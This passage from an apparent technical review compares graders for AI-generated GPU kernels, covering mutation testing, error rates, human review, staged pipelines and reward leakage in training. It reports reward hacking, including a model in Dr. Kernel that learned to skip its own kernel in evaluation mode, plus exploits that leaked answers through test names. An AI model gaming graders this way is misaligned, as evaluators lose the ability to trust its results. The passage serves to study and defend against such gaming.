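| Changed meaning, such as wrong tie-breaking | 858 | 14.9% |
| Array boundaries | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% |

Arithmetic faults are the easiest to catch and make up almost half of the mutants, so they lower the average miss rate. If each kind of fault had equal weight, the miss rate would be 28%. Nobody knows which mix best represents the mistakes that agents make, so it is safer to report the rate for each kind separately.

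Most of the mutants behind the precision figure only temporarily stored a result as a 16-bit number, and KernelBench's developers had deliberately set a tolerance that allows lower precision. Accepting such a mutant is a mistake only if the task requires full precision.

Mutants are good for comparing graders because every grader is tested on the same faults. *KernelBench-Verified* added scaled inputs and a tighter tolerance together, and its developers couldn't say how much each had contributed. Du and colleagues tested both changes on their mutants. Detection rose by 8.5 percentage points, of which 4.0 came from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance.

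Surviving mutants can also guide new tests. Du and colleagues asked a language model to write inputs that would expose 1,154 mutants missed by KernelBench's check. When they told it only that tests may miss subtle bugs, its inputs caught 42.9%. When they described the kinds of fault that escape and the range of safe input sizes, its inputs caught 61.0%, though this version also had more tries per problem. When they showed it ten of the mutants, its inputs caught 57.3%, apparently because it fitted them too closely to those examples. A developer who improves a grader this way needs to hold back some mutants for the final measurement.

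Compilation used to make mutation testing slow for GPU code. Building one mutant as a PyTorch extension took about 200 seconds, so building all 10,303 would have taken about 570 hours. Du and colleagues used NVIDIA's run-time compiler instead, which took 84 milliseconds per mutant, or about 14 minutes in total. The whole study used around 30 GPU-hours, which most developers of a grader could get.

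### Known bugs and known-correct programs

A small set of planted bugs is useful as a smoke test, but it can't rank good graders. Sarkar's ten bugs, for example, produced eleven perfect scores. By the formula used earlier for random tests, a grader that catches all ten bugs could still have a miss rate of up to 26%.

The strategies differed in how many of the collection's 16 correct kernels they wrongly flagged. KernelMutate's directed suite, which concentrates on likely faults, flagged two, its full suite flagged seven, and seven strategies flagged none. Even a strategy that flags none of the 16 could have a false reject rate of up to 17%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 correct kernels with no false alarms.

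The controls should be as varied as the candidates, with several correct implementations of each task. A grader that accepts a copy of the reference may still reject a correct fused kernel because it adds numbers in a different order.

For *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha wrote 19 deliberately broken kernels. Each uses one trick, such as returning its input or working at only one shape. An automatic test checks that their verifier rejects all 19 and accepts the correct reference. Anyone who changes a grader can rerun a test like this in minutes. Including the correct reference catches changes that make the grader reject everything.

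Shah and Shrestha also ran seven of their own kernels through the verifier. One failed the test of new array shapes because it didn't check that two of its inputs had matching sizes. After they added that check to both the kernel and its reference, all seven passed. But the shape test then applied to only one of the seven, so this control provides little evidence about how often the test rejects correct kernels. That false alarm rate matters because 18.1% of the AI-written kernels the test applied to failed it.

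Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks, both whole networks, where the reference itself can't pass because its single-precision result differs from its double-precision result by more than the tolerance. In one task the difference reaches 0.74. No grader can judge candidates fairly on such a task, and the easiest fix is to drop it.

### Error rates of six graders

Planted faults don't show how a grader performs on the programs that agents submit. In KernelAudit, Li and colleagues ran six graders on their 716 candidates and compared the verdicts with those of their own, stricter audit. The audit passed 172 candidates, failed 397 and reached no verdict on 147. They adapted four of the graders, including KernelGYM, the training environment of *Dr. Kernel* (2026), from released code. They rebuilt the other two, DeepReinforce and MusaCoder, from published descriptions.

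| Grader | Accepted candidates that fail the audit | Bad candidates accepted | Good candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 56.4% | 51.1% | 8.7% |
| KernelBench | 65.8% | 75.1% | 9.9% |
| KernelGYM | 66.9% | 83.1% | 5.2% |
| robust-kbench | 63.7% | 66.8% | 12.2% |
| DeepReinforce | 62.6% | 67.8% | 6.4% |
| MusaCoder | 51.7% | 42.6% | 8.1% |

Here "good" and "bad" mean that the candidate passed or failed the audit, and the table leaves out the 147 candidates without a verdict.

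The first column of percentages depends on the candidates as well as the grader. For example, a grader might accept 10% of bad candidates and reject 5% of good ones. If 80 of 100 candidates are bad, it accepts 8 bad ones and 19 good ones, so about 30% of what it accepts is bad. If only 10 are bad, it accepts 1 bad one and about 86 good ones, and the share falls to about 1%. The other two columns describe the grader more directly, although they also change with the kinds of fault in the collection.

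KernelGYM, KernelBench and robust-kbench mainly compare outputs on five inputs, with single-precision tolerances of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. As the tolerance tightens, the share of bad candidates accepted falls from 83% to 75% to 67%, while the share of good ones rejected rises from 5% to 10% to 12%. The graders differ in other ways too, so tolerance may not explain all of the change in these rates.

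Tightening the tolerance further can't help much here, because most of the bad candidates broke the audit's rule against calling libraries for the core work. On the two main collections, 52% to 68% of accepted candidates broke that rule, while only 4% to 10% gave wrong outputs. An evaluator who allows library calls would judge all six graders much less harshly.

The choice of planted faults also affects the comparison, because it can favor a grader that looks for those faults. Li and colleagues built 60 candidates to delegate their work, and MusaCoder searches the source code for calls that do this. It accepted only one of the 56 that failed the audit, while the other graders accepted between 39 and 56. Without the 60 candidates, CUDA-Agent accepts a smaller share of bad candidates than MusaCoder does.

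### Blind human review

The audit can also be wrong, so two people independently reviewed 120 of the candidates. They saw the code and the results of fresh runs, but not the verdicts of the audit or the graders. They disagreed about 29 candidates, and a third person settled those. The first two reviewers agreed on 91% of the candidates about whether the output was correct, but on only 80% about whether the program delegated its work.

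The sample deliberately overrepresented the less common verdicts, so Li and colleagues weighted the results to represent all 716 candidates. When both the audit and the human reviewers gave a clear verdict, the audit failed 96.4% of the candidates the reviewers judged bad, but also 37.4% of those they judged good.

Part of the gap comes from different rules. The reviewers accepted a library call if the candidate's description declared it, but the audit often didn't. In seven cases, the reviewers agreed with the audit about what the program did but disagreed about whether the task allowed it. On the two main collections, the reviewers would have failed between 44% and 52% of the candidates that each grader accepted, compared with 56% to 71% for the audit. Disagreements between reviewers and a grader measure the grader's errors only if both use the same written rules.

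### Safety and coverage

A grader that rarely accepts a bad candidate may accept very few candidates overall. Li and colleagues had each grader choose the first candidate it accepted for each of 232 tasks, with five candidates per task. They compared these choices with those of a strict gate that chose only among candidates that had passed their audit, preferring the fastest. People then judged the choices.

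| Grader | Tasks with a choice | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 40.1% | 15.1% |
| KernelBench | 78.9% | 35.0% |
| KernelGYM | 90.5% | 34.8% |
| robust-kbench | 74.6% | 40.5% |
| DeepReinforce | 73.7% | 30.4% |
| MusaCoder | 72.0% | 29.9% |
| Strict gate | 26.7% | 1.6% to 3.2% |

"Unsafe" covers undeclared library calls as well as wrong answers. People judged 60 of the strict gate's 62 choices clean and one unsafe. They hadn't reviewed the other, which explains the range.

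Because it was cautious, the strict gate excluded many good candidates. It made only 60 or 61 choices that people did not label unsafe, compared with between 79 and 137 for the existing graders. Most of the loss came from missing evidence. Of the 1,160 candidates, 789 were inconclusive and only 187 had failed. For 956 of the 1,160, the gate also relied on older test records that lacked some of the audit's current checks.

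Which grader is best depends on how much harm an unsafe choice does. Suppose each clean choice adds one point and each unsafe choice subtracts c points. CUDA-Agent's 79 clean and 14 unsafe choices score 79 − 14c. The strict gate scores 60 − 2c if the unreviewed candidate is unsafe. Once c exceeds about 1.6, the gate scores higher than CUDA-Agent and the other five graders. The penalty c is probably much larger than 1.6 for code that a whole research team will build on, but it may be smaller for a rough first ranking of many attempts.

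### What the checks cost

| Check | Hours per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|
| Five random draws | 24.7 |
| 32 random draws | 87.0 |
| KernelMutate's directed suite | 57.5 |
| KernelMutate's full suite | 77.7 |
| Compute Sanitizer | 89.1 |
| RESOLVE's determinism test | About 24 |
| RESOLVE's full workflow | About 2,400 |

The first five figures are averages from KernelMutate, measured on NVIDIA's A800 GPU. The last two are scaled up from medians that Vedadi Gargary and colleagues measured on the faster H100: 88 seconds for the determinism test and 143 minutes for the full workflow on 14 kernels. Both are elapsed times, and agents spend most of the full workflow writing specifications and proofs. The median kernel also used 5.7 million input tokens. The table is therefore only a rough guide to relative cost.

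In KernelMutate, the full suite looks faster than 32 random draws because testing stops at the first failure and the suite flagged almost four times as many candidates. The full suite would take longer on a pool of mostly correct candidates, since nearly every candidate would have to go through every test.

The number of candidates flagged per hour is a poor measure of a test suite's value. Eight tests in 16-bit formats flagged 682 candidates as part of a set that took only 23.7 hours per 1,000 candidates, but nearly all of these failures were in formats that the task may not require. The directed suite, which uses patterns in the source code to decide which inputs to try first, flagged the same 692 candidates as the full suite in 26% less time. For 16 of them, however, it found only a 16-bit failure where the full suite had found one in single precision. If the task requires only single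 precision, the directed suite would have missed those 16.

Startup takes much of the time. With five random draws, the first call accounts for 13.4 of the 24.7 hours, or about 48 seconds per candidate, and presumably includes compilation. A grader can save time by compiling each candidate once and reusing the result for several tests, as long as it still starts fresh processes where isolation requires them.

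People's time is harder to estimate. Someone has to write and prove the metamorphic relations, supply correct kernels as controls and decide whether an alarm is real. Li and colleagues didn't measure how long it took to write the references for KernelAudit, and Vedadi Gargary and colleagues didn't report how long they spent reading RESOLVE's specifications. If judging one alarm takes 20 minutes, 300 alarms take 100 hours, which is more than the machine time for most of the automatic checks in the table.

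A grader should save the input, both outputs, the tolerance and the software versions for every failure, which makes it easier to check later whether the alarm was false. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the full suite's alarms on Sarkar's correct kernels were false, because the test program had saved neither the outputs nor the size of the errors.

### A staged pipeline for 1,000 candidates

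Since a candidate has to pass every check, a grader can save time by running the checks in a sensible order. Suppose checks 1 and 2 cost c₁ and c₂ per candidate and reject shares q₁ and q₂ independently. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ on average. This is the cheaper order when

c₁/q₁ < c₂/q₂

In KernelMutate, five random draws took 24.7 hours per 1,000 candidates and rejected 21% of them. Compute Sanitizer took 89.1 hours per 1,000 and flagged 6% of the candidates it could run. Dividing the hours by the fraction rejected or flagged gives about 118 for the random draws and about 1,400 for Compute Sanitizer, so the random draws should come first.

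A grader can skip more work when only the fastest correct candidate for each task matters. Suppose an agent has made 100 attempts at each of ten tasks. The grader runs all 1,000 candidates on five fresh random inputs in isolated processes and times those that pass. If 65% pass, as in KernelMutate, 650 remain. The grader then tests the ten fastest for each task more thoroughly, checks the three fastest that pass for races and memory errors, and attempts a proof only for the winner.

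| Stage | Candidates | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random inputs | 1,000 | 89 seconds | 25 hours |
| Full suite of chosen inputs | 100 | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| Determinism test and Compute Sanitizer | 30 | 7 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| RESOLVE's full workflow | 10 | 143 minutes | 24 hours |

The plan allows ten minutes for the full suite, about twice KernelMutate's average, because most of these candidates should pass every test. The plan takes about 70 hours, while running every stage on every candidate would take about 2,700. These estimates exclude the time for speed measurements and assume that the published times also apply to other tasks and GPUs.

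The number of candidates at each stage shouldn't be fixed. If an agent finds a shortcut that the random inputs don't expose, all ten of the fastest candidates for a task may use it. The grader should then move down the ranking until enough candidates pass. It should do the same if a winner fails a later check. A person should review any winner that nobody can prove correct.

Adding stages also increases false rejects. If three stages each reject 3% of correct candidates independently, together they reject about 9%. Adding stages may reduce misses less than expected, because similar checks miss the same faults, so a second stage is most useful when it tests for something different from the first. In the study by Du and colleagues, 643 mutants escaped KernelBench's check, all of *KernelBench-Verified*'s scalings and a fuzzer. Only inputs chosen for the particular task caught them.

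### Training loops and one-off evaluations

This pipeline suits a one-off evaluation, where the final result can wait a few days. The evaluator can show the agent the first stage's verdicts while it works, and keep the later stages and their inputs secret until it has finished. People can then read the ten winning programs.

Reinforcement learning needs a quick score for every program, not just the best one. At KernelMutate's speed, testing a million programs with five random draws each would take about 25,000 hours, which leaves little time for stronger checks. *Dr. Kernel* includes a fast check for one known exploit. Its model had learned to write programs that skipped their own kernel when PyTorch was in evaluation mode, so the grader now rejects a program if no custom kernel runs in either training or evaluation mode.

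Repeated errors are a particular problem in training. A grader that makes random mistakes sometimes rewards a wrong program and sometimes doesn't, so much of the error averages out. But if a fixed test suite misses a bug, it rewards the same wrong program every time.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much it harms training to reward a model using tests that accept wrong code. Zhang trained a small language model on 250 Python tasks, rewarding it according to each task's original tests, about three on average. A second copy trained on the same tasks with about 105 newer tests per task. Each version trained for 400 steps with five seeds. On unseen tasks, the copy trained with more tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher, and Zhang could rule out an advantage above 0.75 points. The share of reward that went to programs that failed the newer tests didn't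 grow during training. About half of that reward went to code that was actually wrong, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

In this experiment, the models apparently did not learn to exploit the weak tests during training. But they had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the runs were short, so the result is weak evidence about much more capable models such as o3.

Zhang also found a way to predict, with little compute, where a test suite will accept wrong solutions. Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false accepts that occurred during training. A developer of a kernel grader could do the same by running both a slow, strict grader and the fast training grader on a sample of programs.

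*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests a grader on answers built to fool it. It generates these answers automatically, runs a lax and a strict version of the grader on each one, and records where they disagree. This is differential testing with graders in place of compilers. It can find only the errors that the strict version doesn't share.

Testing before training isn't enough, because the model keeps producing new kinds of programs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of tasks during one large run, even though the developers had audited the tasks in advance. Some public coding tasks had leaked the answer through the names of hidden tests or the project's history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on the tasks before training, which exposed many exploits that the developers had not seen in training, so tasks need checking both before and during training.

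During training, developers can run the slow checks on a random sample of the programs that earned a high reward. If all 300 programs in a sample are correct, the share of wrong ones among high-reward programs is probably below 1%. Running the full suite on 300 programs would take 50 hours at ten minutes each, which is practical once a week in a large run. It is also worth checking a separate sample of the fastest programs, since exploits are likely to be more common there. If developers find a false accept in either sample, they can fix the grader, add the program to its set of known bugs and rerun the known-correct controls before training continues.
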